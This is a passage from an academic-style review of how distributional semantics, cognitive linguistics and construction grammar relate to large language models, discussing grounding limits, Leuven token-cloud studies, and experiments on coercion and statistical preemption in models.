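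The theorem assumes little beyond a fixed list of meanings and a definite probability for each combination of meaning, context and utterance. To apply it to communication, Cheng and Cotterell also assume that speaker and listener share the same context and that people who have the context generally understand each other, and they consider one message at a time.

They also offer a version for continuous meanings, such as colours, where a program succeeds if its guess is within a distance ε of the right answer. They set reference points at least 2ε apart and treat any successful guess as a correct choice of the reference point nearest to the true meaning. This step can fail. Suppose the reference points are the corners of a square with sides of length 2ε, and the speaker's four equally likely meanings lie close to the centre, one in each quarter. If the utterance gives no clue which is meant,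 a program that always guesses the centre is always within ε, yet the formula caps its success rate below 40%. The version for a fixed list is sound, but the continuous version needs a further condition on where the meanings lie.

Cheng and Cotterell tested the limits on six models, three trained on text alone and three trained on images as well. One task used 904,996 lines of Mandarin television subtitles, about a fifth of which left out a pronoun, and the models had to identify which of 12 pronouns the speaker meant. A simple rule, choosing the pronoun in the sentence or *I* if there was none, was correct 85% of the time. The models barely improved on this, and the calculated ceiling was about 93%. In the other task, people had described one of three coloured squares to a partner, for example as "Darkish red", and the models had to identify the colour from the description. All the models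 again stayed below the ceiling.

A person given only a single subtitle would face the same limit. It is a limit on interpreting utterances out of context, although the paper's title suggests a limit on what a learner without senses can know about language. The models trained on images received no pictures in these tests, so their training could not have helped them see who was speaking to whom.

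In ordinary use, a chatbot receives the earlier conversation and often documents or photographs, all of which count as context under Cheng and Cotterell's definition. They mention added context as a subject for later work. They tested only models with up to 14 billion parameters, but the theorem does not depend on model size.

William Merrill and colleagues (2021) had reached a related conclusion by a different route. They showed that for some artificial languages in which the meaning of an expression depends on context, no learner can determine from text alone whether two expressions mean the same, even with unlimited data. Neither result establishes how much of the meaning of English depends on unwritten context. How serious the limit is in practice depends on this amount, which must vary with the kind of text. An encyclopedia article states most of what its readers need, whereas a television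 subtitle leaves much of it to the picture. Where the missing context can be put into words, a model trained only on text can use it too. For example, if the text says that two friends have just finished dinner and one is asking the other for chewing gum, the model has what it needs to supply the missing *you*.

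## Cognitive linguistics and distributional methods

Cognitive linguists accept the main point of the grounding objection because they treat meaning as conceptualization, a speaker's way of conceiving of a thing or situation. Ronald Langacker uses the term for "any kind of mental experience". In a 1998 passage that Lenci quotes, he includes sensations, movements, emotions and abstract concepts, as well as a person's grasp of the physical, social, cultural and linguistic context.

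On this account, two sentences can describe the same event and still differ in meaning. Blache, Rambelli and colleagues (2024), in *Composing or Not Composing?*, discuss two verbs that show this well:

- Angela bought the book from Pete for ten dollars.
- Pete sold the book to Angela for ten dollars.

"Angela bought the book from Pete" and "Pete sold the book to Angela" are true in the same situations, so a theory that equates meaning with truth conditions gives them the same meaning. A cognitive linguist would say that they construe the same scene differently. Both evoke what the linguist Charles Fillmore called a frame, here a commercial transaction with a buyer, a seller, goods and money. *Buy* presents the transaction from the buyer's side and lets the speaker leave Pete out ("Angela bought the book"). *Sell* presents it from the seller's side and lets the speaker leave Angela out ("Pete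 sold the book"). The choice of verb also affects how other words are understood. *Wisely* describes Angela in "Angela wisely bought the book" but Pete in "Pete wisely sold the book".

### Prototypes and the body

Cognitive linguists also reject the traditional idea that every category has a definition that all its members satisfy. They prefer prototype theory, which grew out of Eleanor Rosch's experiments in the 1970s. In this theory, a category has a core of typical members and a periphery of less typical ones.

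Geeraerts, Speelman and colleagues (2024), in *Lexical Variation and Change*, describe a 1994 study in which members of their research group at the University of Leuven looked for prototype structure in clothes. They collected pictures of garments from Dutch magazines, along with the names the magazines gave them. They coded each *vest* (Dutch for a cardigan) for length, fastening, material and sleeves. A garment coded 2332 reaches roughly to the waist, has a single row of buttons, is finely knitted and has long sleeves. The garments that combined most of the common features were also the ones that appeared most often under the name *vest*, as prototype theory predicts. The coding represented each garment as a row of numbers, much as a distributional model represents a word.

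Cognitive linguists argue that even abstract concepts depend on perception and action, a dependence they call embodiment. For example, English speakers say that prices rise and fall. In 1980, George Lakoff and Mark Johnson traced this to everyday experiences, such as seeing the water level go up when someone pours more into a glass. On this view, a speaker who has never read about economics already has the basis for understanding that prices are "up".

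### What the two approaches share, and where they collide

Cognitive linguists and distributional semanticists both start from how people use language. Many cognitive linguists hold a usage-based theory, in which speakers abstract their knowledge of language from the utterances they experience. Miller and Charles made much the same claim about words.

Cognitive linguists and distributional semanticists also both expect meaning to vary by degrees. Geeraerts and colleagues cite a chain of examples from Alan Cruse. One can say that John likes blondes and racehorses, racehorses and fast cars, cars and elegant clothes, and so on through aftershave and vintage port to marshmallows. No step sounds odd, but "John likes blondes and marshmallows" does. Cruse concluded that it makes no sense to count the senses of *like*, because its meaning is "a seamless fabric of meaning-potential". A vector space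 can represent this easily, because it places uses at different distances from each other without requiring boundaries between senses.

Neither cognitive linguistics nor distributional semantics draws a sharp line between the meaning of a word and knowledge of the world. Nobody can understand *sell* without knowing something about money and ownership. Likewise, the vector for *dog* reflects the word's association with vets and barking, whether or not a lexicographer would include them in the definition.

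Cognitive linguists hold that conceptualization explains how words are distributed in text, while on the strong distributional hypothesis, distribution also partly explains conceptualization. Lenci points out that cognitive linguists agree on this point with formal semanticists, their usual opponents. Both locate meaning outside the text, cognitive linguists in speakers' concepts and formal semanticists in things in the world.

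An example from the nineteenth-century linguist Hermann Paul, which Geeraerts and colleagues discuss for another purpose, supports the cognitive linguists. The word *corn* once covered every kind of grain, but it came to mean wheat in England, oats in Scotland and maize in the United States because those were the grains farmers there mostly grew. Corpora from the three countries would show *corn* appearing with different words, but the crops differed before the usage did.

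However, Paul held that a meaning that at first depends on the situation can become conventional if speakers use it often enough. Someone in a city could then learn from sentences alone that *corn* is maize. Geeraerts and colleagues add that an interpretation leaves a trace in a speaker's memory that deepens each time the speaker uses or hears it. Langacker agrees that people can store what they could also work out from a rule, and calls the opposite assumption the "rule/list fallacy".

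So cognitive linguists already accept that use shapes what speakers know. Their disagreement with the strong distributional hypothesis seems to be about whether the words around a word can shape its meaning by themselves, or only as part of whole occasions of use, with their speakers, purposes and surroundings. This is a narrower question than whether distribution explains meaning or meaning explains distribution. Langacker's definition counts the linguistic context as part of conceptualization, so it is hard for him to deny that distribution contributes to meaning.

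### Distributional methods as tools

Cognitive linguists adopted distributional methods despite the dispute over causes, because they needed better evidence than their own intuitions. Some semanticists had argued that speakers can discover the meaning of a word by reflecting on it. Geeraerts and colleagues reply that anyone who tries this with *clown* will imagine situations in which they would use the word and look for what these have in common. Someone who does this is already studying how the word is used, but with a small sample of imagined uses.

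Dictionary makers had long worked from collections of real quotations. In the 1980s John Sinclair, a follower of Firth, based a new English dictionary on a computer corpus of 20 million words, and in 1989 Church and Hanks proposed PMI as a way to find the words that typically accompany a given word. Geeraerts and colleagues classify the methods by how linguists find the relevant features of a context and how they group the uses:

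| | Linguist selects the features | Statistics select the features |
|---|---|---|
| Linguist groups the uses | Traditional dictionary making | Collocation analysis |
| Statistics group the uses | Behavioural profiles | Vector models |

In collocation analysis, a program lists the words that occur near *bank*, and a linguist notices that *cashier* and *overdraft* belong to one kind of bank and *cod* and *sailing* to another. Behavioural profiles, which Stefan Gries and Dagmar Divjak introduced to the study of word meaning in 2006, divide the work the opposite way. A linguist annotates a sample of sentences by hand for many properties, such as the kind of subject or object, and a statistical program looks for patterns. A word's profile then consists of the share of its sentences that have each property. With invented figures for three English verbs:

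| | Subject is a person | Object is a machine | Formal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *start* | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| *begin* | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| *commence* | 50% | 0% | 90% |

If each row is treated as a point, with 60% as 0.6, *start* and *begin* are 0.22 apart, and *begin* and *commence* are 0.61 apart. The profiles also show how the verbs differ. People start cars but do not begin them, and *commence* differs mostly in style.

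Divjak used the method to compare near-synonyms. Gries applied it to *run*, first identifying the verb's senses and then relating them to properties of the sentences. A study like Gries's cannot discover how many senses a word has, because the linguist has already decided. Dylan Glynn avoided this problem in his study of *annoy* by not assuming any senses. He annotated the cause of the annoyance and the people involved, then used a program to group the sentences.

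Behavioural profiles rely on hand annotation, which is slow, and the results depend on which properties the linguist thought to include. But a linguist can record properties that neighbouring words may not reveal, such as whether somebody acted on purpose. These properties may matter most to a theory of construal, which makes behavioural profiles a more natural tool for cognitive linguists than word2vec vectors.

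### From occurrences to clouds

The Leuven group wanted to study far more text than anyone can annotate. They kept their focus on individual occurrences, which linguists call tokens (not to be confused with the tokens of language models), because a single vector for a whole word mixes its senses, as with *mouse*. In Belgian Dutch, *vest* can also mean the jacket of a suit, and adding up the features of all garments called *vest* would hide the fact that lapels and knitted fabric rarely occur together.

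They chose counting models, although they acknowledge that models like BERT are better for practical applications, because they wanted to see why a program had grouped two occurrences together. They illustrate the procedure with three sentences containing *study*:

- Would you like to study lexicography?
- They study this in computational linguistics as well.
- I eat chocolate while I study.

The sentences share no other word, so a direct comparison of their contexts would find all three equally different. The program therefore replaces each informative context word with that word's own vector, which it has computed from the whole corpus. If a sentence has several such words, it adds their vectors together. Geeraerts and colleagues compare this to judging two of Picasso's dinner parties by the circles in which his companions usually moved. With their PMI values from a corpus of web English,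 and zero in place of negative or missing values, the sentences become:

| Context words used | *language* | *word* | *English* | *speak* | *Flemish* | *eat* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *lexicography* | 3.51 | 2.18 | 2.19 | 2.09 | 0 | 0 |
| *computational*, *linguistics* | 5.97 | 1.07 | 3.16 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| *chocolate* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.28 | 3.08 |

The first two sentences now have a cosine of 0.89, and each has a cosine of 0 with the third. (The book gives the first two a cosine of 0.96, apparently because it used the figures for *linguistics* in the first sentence.)

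The program computes the distances between all occurrences of the word and passes them to the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN, which groups occurrences in dense regions and leaves stray ones unassigned. This suits prototype theory, since each cluster has a dense core and a thinner edge. Another program draws the occurrences as dots on a flat map, where the clusters look like clouds. A linguist then reads the sentences in each cloud and works out what they have in common.

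As with other counting models, the result depends on window width and other settings. The group varied these settings, which can produce hundreds of models for a single word, and used another clustering program to pick a few representative models to inspect. No combination of settings worked best for every word.

### When clusters and senses disagree

People had also labelled each occurrence with a dictionary sense, so the group could check whether the clouds matched. Sometimes they did. For *haken*, occurrences near sports terms meant tripping somebody up, and occurrences near hobby terms meant crocheting. Other words came out differently:

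| Dutch word | Senses | What the clusters followed |
|---|---|---|
| *heilzaam* | healing; beneficial in general | the noun it describes, such as *werking* ("effect") or *invloed* ("influence") |
| *herstructureren* | restructure something; restructure a company; (of a company) undergo restructuring | nearby words such as "company" and "thoroughly", or grammatical words such as the passive auxiliary |
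| *herroepen* | annul a decision; take back a statement | legal vocabulary, which mixed the two senses |
| *blik* | glance; view; tin | two fixed phrases about glances, with almost everything else in one huge cluster |

For *heilzaam*, the program and the people relied on the same misleading clue, the word *werking*. A newspaper can write that a substance in tomatoes has a *heilzame werking* on the prostate, or that a legal procedure would have had a *heilzame werking* on a railway project. The people who labelled the sentences often marked *werking* as a word that had helped them decide, although it occurs with both senses. PMI does not distinguish the senses either, because it measures how strongly a context word is associated with *heilzaam* rather than with other words, not whether it is associated with one sense of *heilzaam* rather than the other.

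The substitution that brought *lexicography* and *linguistics* together is the method's most useful step, but it also combined two uses of *herroepen* that a reader would keep apart. The verb's frequent object *uitspraak* can mean either a verdict or a statement. Because the vector for *uitspraak* is close to those of "court" and "conviction", the program put politicians who took back a statement in the same cluster as courts that annulled a ruling.

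The most noticeable clusters often captured a typical context of one sense rather than the whole sense. For example, *heet* ("hot") had a cluster for food, and *grijs* ("grey") had one for cars. Geeraerts and colleagues conclude that equating clusters with senses is "largely misguided". That seems right for their models, but contextual vectors like those Pavlick reviews might follow senses more closely. The Leuven procedure could start from such vectors, but it would lose the transparency that led the group to prefer count-based vectors.

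### The fog of meaning

A mismatch between clusters and senses is evidence against the clusters only if the senses are a reliable standard, and Geeraerts and colleagues doubt that they are. Their opening example is a 2013 cover of *The Economist* that showed the Italian politicians Silvio Berlusconi and Beppe Grillo under the words "Send in the clowns". Grillo had been a professional comedian, whereas Berlusconi was a clown only figuratively. Yet the caption describes both men with a single plural noun, so it is unclear whether *clown* has one sense here or two.

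Linguists have tests for whether a word has more than one sense, but the tests conflict. One can say of a bitch called Lady that she is a dog but not a dog, meaning not a male one, which suggests that *dog* has two senses. A test based on definitions gives only one, because every male dog is also a dog in the general sense. The same test can also give different results in different sentences. "Judy's dissertation is thought provoking and yellowed with age" sounds odd, as though *dissertation* had to mean both a text and a pile of paper, but "Judy's dissertation is still thought provoking though yellowed with age" sounds fine.

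Geeraerts and colleagues expect the same trouble with modern methods, which study the things people refer to, their behaviour in experiments, or the contexts of words. None of these is the obvious standard for judging the others. They cite work by Vankrunkelsven and colleagues in which word associations were better than vectors from text at predicting properties such as how concrete a word is or the age at which people learn it. They do not conclude that associations are the better method overall, since each method may capture something different. The group suggests that meanings themselves may be unclear, and that perhaps "the fog [is] the thing we are looking at", whereas linguists usually assume that there are clear meanings behind the fog.

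This is a sensible warning for anyone who scores models against a dictionary, but taken too far, it would leave no way to tell a poor model from an unclear meaning. *Clown* on the magazine cover really is unclear, but few Dutch readers would confuse annulling a verdict with taking back a remark, so the mixed cluster for *herroepen* is better described as an error in the program's output.

Researchers can use distributional methods to compare words across thousands of texts. Heylen (2017), in *Modelling Meaning*, studied *allochtoon* and *migrant*, two Dutch words for immigrants, in Belgian newspapers. Of 10,000 nouns, *migrant* had the contexts most similar to those of *allochtoon*. He used a program to cluster the words most strongly associated with the two nouns, such as those for jobs, racism and voting rights, and labelled the clusters by hand. He then measured how close each noun was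 to each cluster, year by year, in popular and quality newspapers. *Allochtoon* became the more frequent word and took over some contexts from *migrant*, while in other contexts one of the two words became more specialized.

This comes close to measuring construal, because the choice between the two words can present the same people in different ways. But it still requires inferring how people think from text. A political row about voting rights would change which words appear near *migrant* for a year or two, even if no reader came to think of migrants differently.

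### Vectors inside constructions

Blache and colleagues, including Lenci, try to combine Construction Grammar with distributional semantics in what they call Distributional Construction Grammar. They start from Construction Grammar, which describes a language as a stock of constructions, learned pairings of a form with a meaning or function. A construction can be a single word, an idiom, or a pattern such as "the larger the audience, the easier the show", whose meaning doesn't come from any single word. In most versions of the theory, linguists write the meanings by hand, but Blache and colleagues want to take part of them from corpora.

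Their grammar has constructions, frames and events. Frames hold general knowledge of a kind of situation, and events adapt a frame to particular participants. The entry for *read*, somewhat simplified, looks like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Form | the verb *read*, with a subject (1) and an object (2) |
| Frame | reading, in which (1) is the reader and (2) is the thing read |
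| Vectors | one for *read*, one for its typical subject and one for its typical object |
| Event for a reading student | (1) has the vector of *student* and (2) has the vector of *book* |

The numbers link grammar to meaning, so whatever fills the subject position also fills the role of reader. A program can build the vector for a typical subject from the most characteristic subjects of *read* in a corpus. When a listener hears "Students read", the words activate the event, which leads the listener to expect *book* as the object. Similarly, "give students" might raise an expectation of *exercises*, and "give children" of *sweets*.

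Traditional grammars of this type combine two entries by unification, which succeeds if their features are compatible and fails otherwise. Blache and colleagues add similarity between vectors, which comes in degrees and can make up for an imperfect match. They also adapt a formula from research on memory to determine how active a construction, frame or event i is:

Aᵢ = Bᵢ + Σ Wⱼ Fⱼ Sⱼᵢ

Bᵢ is the starting activation of i, which is higher if the listener has met i often or recently. The sum runs over the cues j in the sentence, where Wⱼ is the weight of a cue and Sⱼᵢ is the strength of its association with i. The new term, Fⱼ, compares the vector of the actual word with that of the typical word. Suppose the starting activation is 1 and there is one cue with weight 1 and strength 2. If *students* has an F of 0.8 as a subject of *read*, the activation is 2.6, compared with 1.2 for *carburettors*,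 with an F of 0.1. Blache and colleagues describe F as an evaluation of distance and have not settled on a measure. F has to behave like a similarity, because with a plain distance a worse match would increase the activation.

The formula is also meant to cover idioms. Most English speakers recognize "put all your eggs in one basket" after the first few words. In the proposed grammar, these words and their order activate the whole idiom, so the listener understands that it is about taking a risk without first combining the meanings of *eggs* and *basket*. When no stored construction covers a sentence, the listener composes its meaning step by step.

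This design has not been tested. Blache and colleagues call the paper mainly theoretical and leave the details of the formula to later corpus studies and experiments. Linguists still write the frames, including roles such as the reader and the thing read, and the vectors only supply typical participants. A cognitive linguist could accept this without conceding that distribution creates the concept of reading.

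### How much each use assumes

Behavioural profiles, the Leuven clouds and Heylen's newspaper study need only the weak distributional hypothesis. Like Levin's classification of verbs, they let a linguist infer meanings from uses without assuming that the uses formed anyone's concepts. The Leuven group can work with a fairly loose correlation between use and meaning, because a person reads the sentences before concluding anything about meaning.

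Distributional Construction Grammar is harder to classify. Blache and colleagues write that their representations of meaning "derive from the distributional statistics observed in text corpora". If this describes only where researchers get their data, it requires only the weak hypothesis. But they also want a cognitively plausible model of comprehension, and if they mean that listeners get their expectations from the same source, they need the strong hypothesis. They mention Lenci's distinction in a footnote but do not say which version they adopt.

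A listener could expect *book* after "Students read" because of other sentences they have encountered, or because they have watched students read. The two sources usually agree, so the grammar works with either. They might disagree for students today, who probably read far more messages than books, although "read a book" may still be the more common phrase. Experimenters could check in a corpus which phrase is more common, ask people what they see students reading, and measure which ending listeners expect. If listeners' expectations matched the corpus rather than what they reported seeing, that would favour the strong hypothesis, at least for this kind of knowledge.

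## Language models as evidence for usage-based grammar

Distributional Construction Grammar takes its vectors from corpora, but linguists still have to write its constructions. Large language models learn to write grammatical English from examples of use, without being given constructions or grammatical rules. Several linguists therefore count the models as support for usage-based theory. The theory's main opponents are generative linguists, who hold that children are born with a language faculty that restricts which grammars they can learn.

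### Goldberg's parallels

The construction grammarian Adele Goldberg makes one version of the claim in *Usage-based constructionist approaches and Large Language Models* (2024). On her view, constructions emerge as a speaker's imperfect memories of similar utterances cluster together. Some of this knowledge is very specific. In a billion-word corpus of American English, *a guess* follows about half the uses of the verb *hazard*. When Goldberg asked 20 English speakers for the next word after "I can't try to hazard", about half answered *a guess*.

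Usage also shapes abstract grammatical patterns. *Give* accounts for about half of all uses of the double object construction, as in "She gave him a cake". Goldberg thinks the construction has taken on the meaning of its most frequent verb, which is why "She baked him a cake" implies that she meant him to have it.

She lists six parallels between this account and the models behind ChatGPT:

| | People | Language models |
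|---|---|---|
| Compression | Memories lose detail, and people generalize to similar cases | Parameters store text imperfectly, and models generalize to similar cases |
| Convention | People conform to their community | Predicting the next word rewards conventional wording |
| Network of constructions | Learned from language, other people's intentions and the surroundings | Learned from text |
| Context | Words and situation | Words only |
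| Links between distant words | Working memory and attention | Attention weights |
| Helpfulness | A natural tendency to cooperate | Training with human feedback |

Some of these parallels are too general to favour any one theory. Goldberg herself says that every model compresses imperfectly. She gives most weight to helpfulness, because older neural networks already compressed and predicted but did not converse like people. She also concedes that models receive far more text than people do, and that people could not learn a new language just by listening to the radio, "even for a billion years", because they need to see what is going on and guess what others intend. So she had privately doubted that a program trained only on text could hold a coherent conversation, until ChatGPT changed her mind.

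### What a proof of concept proves

Futrell and Mahowald make the claim more cautiously. They call language models "working proofs of concept for gradient, usage-based approaches to language", but deny that the models replace linguistic theory. Part of their point is that usage-based linguists, who have long said that grammatical categories have fuzzy edges, could not turn this idea into a system that produces or processes sentences. One group of researchers found vectors in BERT that distinguish subjects from other nouns by degrees. By this measure, the subject of "The dog bit the man" was more subject-like than the subject of "The man was bitten".

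Today's language models are valuable as a proof of concept because they refute the strong version of earlier doubts about statistical learning. In 2015 Everaert and colleagues repeated the claim that statistical methods could not tell "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from the ungrammatical "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" without built-in formal structure. Even researchers who favoured statistical learning were doubtful. Chater and colleagues wrote in 2006 that neural networks for language learning "often scale poorly".

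Ahuja and colleagues trained models on English-like text in which every verb came directly after its subject. This text fits equally well with the rule that a verb agrees with its subject and the rule that it agrees with the nearest noun before it. The models still preferred "The key to the cabinets is on the table" to the version with *are*, as people do.

Data alone don't determine which rule a learner adopts, so any learner needs a preference among the rules that fit its data, which researchers call an inductive bias. Generative linguists traditionally expected this bias to consist of hard limits on the grammars a child could consider. Machine learning researchers have found that very large networks often generalize better than smaller ones, although they used to think that a network flexible enough to memorize its data would generalize badly. Large networks apparently generalize well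 because training favours simple solutions without ruling out others. Futrell and Mahowald conclude that hard limits are not logically necessary, though they might still exist in people.

A language model without built-in rules can still have built-in preferences. Its success does not show that children learn in the same way, any more than a calculator shows how people multiply. The model's success does remove one argument for innate grammar, namely that nothing else could work.

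### Coercion and preemption

A more demanding test is whether models also learn the particular habits that usage-based theorists attribute to speakers. Two of these habits, coercion and statistical preemption, have opposite effects. Coercion lets speakers use a word in a construction it does not suit, because listeners adjust the word's meaning to fit. In "I drank the bottle", *the bottle* comes to mean what was in it. Statistical preemption leads speakers to avoid a combination that would make sense, because they keep hearing another one in its place. English speakers say "the sleeping cat" and "the cat is asleep", but hardly ever "the asleep cat".

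In preemption, learners take the absence of an expected form as evidence that it is not allowed. Suppose that speakers put a typical adjective before its noun 40% of the time, and that a child has heard *asleep* 20 times, always after a verb. If *asleep* were a typical adjective, the probability of this would be 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. The child therefore has good reason to assume that *asleep* does not go before nouns.

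Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026) tested both habits on seven models in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*. They used invented words as well as real ones, since a model may have memorized how people use real words. In the coercion test, four sentences introduced an invented noun as either a container or a substance. In one story, Jim rinsed the *glempkit*, corked it and lifted it by the rim, and "Then he sipped the glempkit". In the other, he squirted the *tropmir* from a bottle and spread it on dough, and "Then he chipped the tropmir". The models had to choose the more natural story. English speakers readily use a container's name for its contents but seldom use a substance's name for its container, and two human annotators chose the *glempkit* type in 94% of cases.

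With real words, the models made the expected choice in 66% to 99% of pairs. With invented words, Qwen3-32B did so in 85% and GPT-5.4 in 75%, but four of the seven models scored between 49% and 60%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with only 60 pairs. The claim that models coerce therefore holds mainly for the larger ones. The test also doesn't show how a model reached its choice, since it could reject chipping a liquid without working out what sipping a *glempkit* means. Goldberg's examples come closer to testing interpretation. GPT-4 correctly explained "she sneezed the foam off the cappuccino", where the idea of making something move comes from the construction rather than from *sneeze*, but Goldberg tried each prompt only once.

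For preemption, Bonial and colleagues took adjectives like *asleep* and *afraid*, paired each with a near-synonym such as *sleeping* or *frightened*, and asked whether the adjective sounded better before the noun ("the asleep cat") or after a verb ("the cat that was asleep"). They then replaced the pairs with invented words, such as *asneld* and *blelming*. The human figures come from an earlier experiment by Boyd and Goldberg, in which people produced sentences instead of choosing between them. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the adjective went before the noun:

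| | *asleep* type | *sleeping* type | *asneld* type | *blelming* type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 78 | 62 | 88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.5 | 95 | 75 | 65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.5 | 97.5 | 80 | 85 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 62.5 | 97.5 | 70 | 57.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 45 | 72.5 | 35 | 42.5 |

With real words, the models avoid "the asleep cat" much as people do. With invented words, people still avoid "the asneld cat", though less strongly, while the models show little or no avoidance, and GPT-5.4 even leans towards it. Yet when Bonial and colleagues asked the models directly which invented words belonged with *asleep*, they were right nearly every time, so they could identify the class but did not apply its restriction to the invented words.

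The third test compared verbs of selling with verbs of hauling, such as *push* or *drag*. Speakers can say "sell her the document" or "sell the document to her", but they avoid the first pattern with hauling verbs ("push me the box"). Bonial and colleagues do not count this as clear preemption, because the meaning of the verbs may explain it. GPT-5.4 chose the first pattern for 37.5% of real selling verbs and 15% of real hauling verbs, and for 32.5% and 20% of invented ones. GPT-4o mini also kept the distinction with invented verbs, but in the other five models the difference shrank to 5 points or less. A restriction connected with meaning seems to carry over to new words more easily than an arbitrary one.

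Bonial and colleagues explain the contrast by the evidence available in text. A coerced phrase is surprising, and the construction shows how to make sense of it, whereas text does not record the phrases that people avoided. This explanation is not quite right for familiar words, because training slightly lowers the probability of *asleep* after *the* whenever another word appears there. The model has had no such training on an invented word, so it would have to infer the restriction from the word's class.

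Another 2026 study, by Wang and colleagues (not the one on BAA and ABA patterns), casts doubt on preemption even for familiar words. Bonial and colleagues report that the experimenters removed sentences like "The magician made the rabbit disappear" from the training text. Such sentences should teach a learner not to say "The magician disappeared the rabbit". Without them, the models assigned the wrong form a lower probability, so the competing pattern seems to have encouraged the wrong form, the opposite of what preemption predicts. However, Wang and colleagues found a weak effect in the expected direction when they removed such sentences for all verbs at once.

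Bonial and colleagues report that when Scivetti and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could infer what follows from a sentence, the models did very well on common constructions but much worse on rarer ones with the same syntax. Usage-based theorists also expect frequency to matter, but people understand many patterns that they seldom hear.

Stronger models have appeared since these tests and may not repeat the failures. The existing results suggest that models learn what English speakers avoid, but not in the way usage-based theorists propose. These results are a proof of concept for learning grammar from use, but not yet for learning it by preemption.

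### Learning without anyone to talk to

Michael Goodale and Salvador Mascarenhas, who defend formal semantics, say that nothing could be more usage-based than a language model trained on enormous amounts of language in use. Some usage-based linguists disagree. In their commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, Bastian Bunzeck, Sina Zarrieß, Stefan Hartmann and Elena Lieven argue that usage-based theory concerns more than frequencies. Children learn what a form means by following another person's attention and working out what that person wants. They say that a language is a probability distribution over strings for a language model, whereas people use language as "a way of acting in the social world".

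They support this with a study of Finnish and Polish children learning verb endings. The children heard the ending for *you* very often, as one would expect, since adults often address them. Yet they used the ending for *I* earlier and more accurately, presumably because children like to talk about themselves. A computational model given the same kind of input learned the more frequent ending first. It was not a large language model, but its results show how a learner without anything to communicate can differ from a child.

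Jennifer Culbertson, Simon Kirby and Kenny Smith study how languages come to have structure. In their experiments, people learn a miniature language and reproduce it, the next participants learn from that version, and so on. If nobody uses the language to communicate, it becomes simpler until it is easy to learn and useless, but structure survives when participants also have to make themselves understood. Language models trained on other models' output degenerate in a similar way. Developers train models largely on texts by people with something to communicate, so the models benefit from a pressure that does not act on them directly.

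In their reply, Futrell and Mahowald accept much of this and object only to treating it as permanent, which they call the "As Good As It Gets Assumption". Developers already train models with human feedback and use them as agents that complete tasks for users, so future models may learn in settings closer to a child's.

This answers the objection if it is a prediction about future models, but not if it is a criticism of the evidence. Models learn most of their grammar in pretraining, before they receive any feedback, and GPT-2 handled subject-verb agreement without feedback training. If interaction is necessary for learning grammar, the success of pretrained models is a problem for usage-based theory. If language use requires interaction by definition, pretrained models do not use language and can hardly support a theory of it. A usage-based linguist can avoid both problems by saying that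 children need interaction because they hear so little language and must learn meanings as well as patterns. The models would then support the part of the theory about statistical learning but provide no evidence about the social part.

### Matching behaviour and finding the mechanism

Philip Resnik, and separately Nair and Phillips, raise a different objection in their commentaries. They agree that the models' linguistic behaviour is striking, but argue that it does not show how people process language. This objection also applies to the comparisons with reaction times and brain recordings. Nair and Phillips welcome language models as tools for estimating how hard a sentence is to process, but hold that describing a reader's mental steps is a separate task.

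Resnik asks readers to imagine aliens who learn to produce human language by reading everything ever written, and who let us examine their brains. He sees no reason to expect their mechanisms to correspond to ours. He also gives a biological example: sharks locate prey by sensing electric fields, and dolphins by echoes.

Futrell and Mahowald draw on the Contravariance Principle, an idea from vision research. Under this principle, a harder problem has fewer solutions because it must satisfy more demands at once, so different systems should arrive at similar ones. Sorting a list of numbers is easy and can be done in many ways, so two programs that both sort correctly may have little in common. Networks trained to recognize objects, however, developed edge detectors and later stages that resemble those in the primate visual system. Resnik doubts that the principle applies to language, since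 he thinks language breaks down into very distinct subproblems. Futrell and Mahowald think people process sound, grammar and meaning together far more than this suggests. They add that language models can inform the study of human language, much as dolphin scientists could learn a great deal from sharks.

They are probably right about the dolphins, but in using this example they concede Resnik's main point. Dolphins that studied sharks would get new hypotheses about catching prey, but they would still have to examine dolphins to find out which hypotheses were true of dolphins. The adjective test is a small example of this in language. GPT-5.4 and English speakers treat *asleep* almost identically, so somebody who tested only real words might conclude that both had learned a general restriction. The results for the made-up word *asneld* show that they had not both done so.

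Raphaël Millière describes a better way to identify a model's own mechanism. Researchers start with a guess about the procedure, for instance that the model stores whether the subject is singular and uses this when it reaches the verb. They run the model on a sentence with a singular subject, replace the part of its internal vectors that supposedly stores this information with the corresponding part from one with a plural subject, and check whether the verb changes as predicted. If it does so across many sentences, the guess is probably right about the model. Finding out whether people use the same procedure requires experiments on people.

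### Children's course of learning

Jeffrey Lidz and Katherine Howitt object that the models fail to explain how a child's knowledge grows. Their main example is the link between a question word and the position where it is interpreted, as in "What do humans need?", where *what* is the object of *need*. Such links can span long stretches of a sentence, but some phrases, which syntacticians call islands, block them. For example, English speakers do not say "What did the engineers ignore the claim that humans need?"

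The same islands block other constructions that look different, such as "It is syntax that engineers ignore the claim that humans need". Generative linguists explain this by saying that all these constructions share one underlying type of link. A learner that relied on surface patterns would have to learn the restriction separately for each construction or discover that the constructions belong together. To test this, Howitt and colleagues (2024) gave a model extra training on sentences like "It was syntax that the humans needed". The model learned the restriction for that construction but lost it in sentences like "Syntax is easy to ignore".

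Later work by Boguraev and colleagues found that models do share internal mechanisms among several of these constructions. Lidz and Howitt reply that this sharing occurs only among constructions that look alike, and that both the result and the method depend on the resemblance.

Children also learn in a particular order. At 15 to 16 months, they know which verbs take an object, and a few months later they understand questions like "What do humans need?" Lidz and Howitt explain the order by saying that a child can notice a missing object only after learning that the verb requires one. They claim that language models inherently do not allow this kind of analysis. This claim is too strong, because researchers can train models on increasing amounts of speech and test them along the way, as Frank did for vocabulary. But his models' learning did not speed up as children's does, which supports the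 narrower criticism that the models develop differently from children.

Futrell and Mahowald answer that a learner that develops differently from children can still show how language learning is possible. They are right, but a proof of concept shows only that. A usage-based theory of child language also has to explain why children learn questions after objects, and a fully trained language model does not help with that.

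### Evidence that fits both theories

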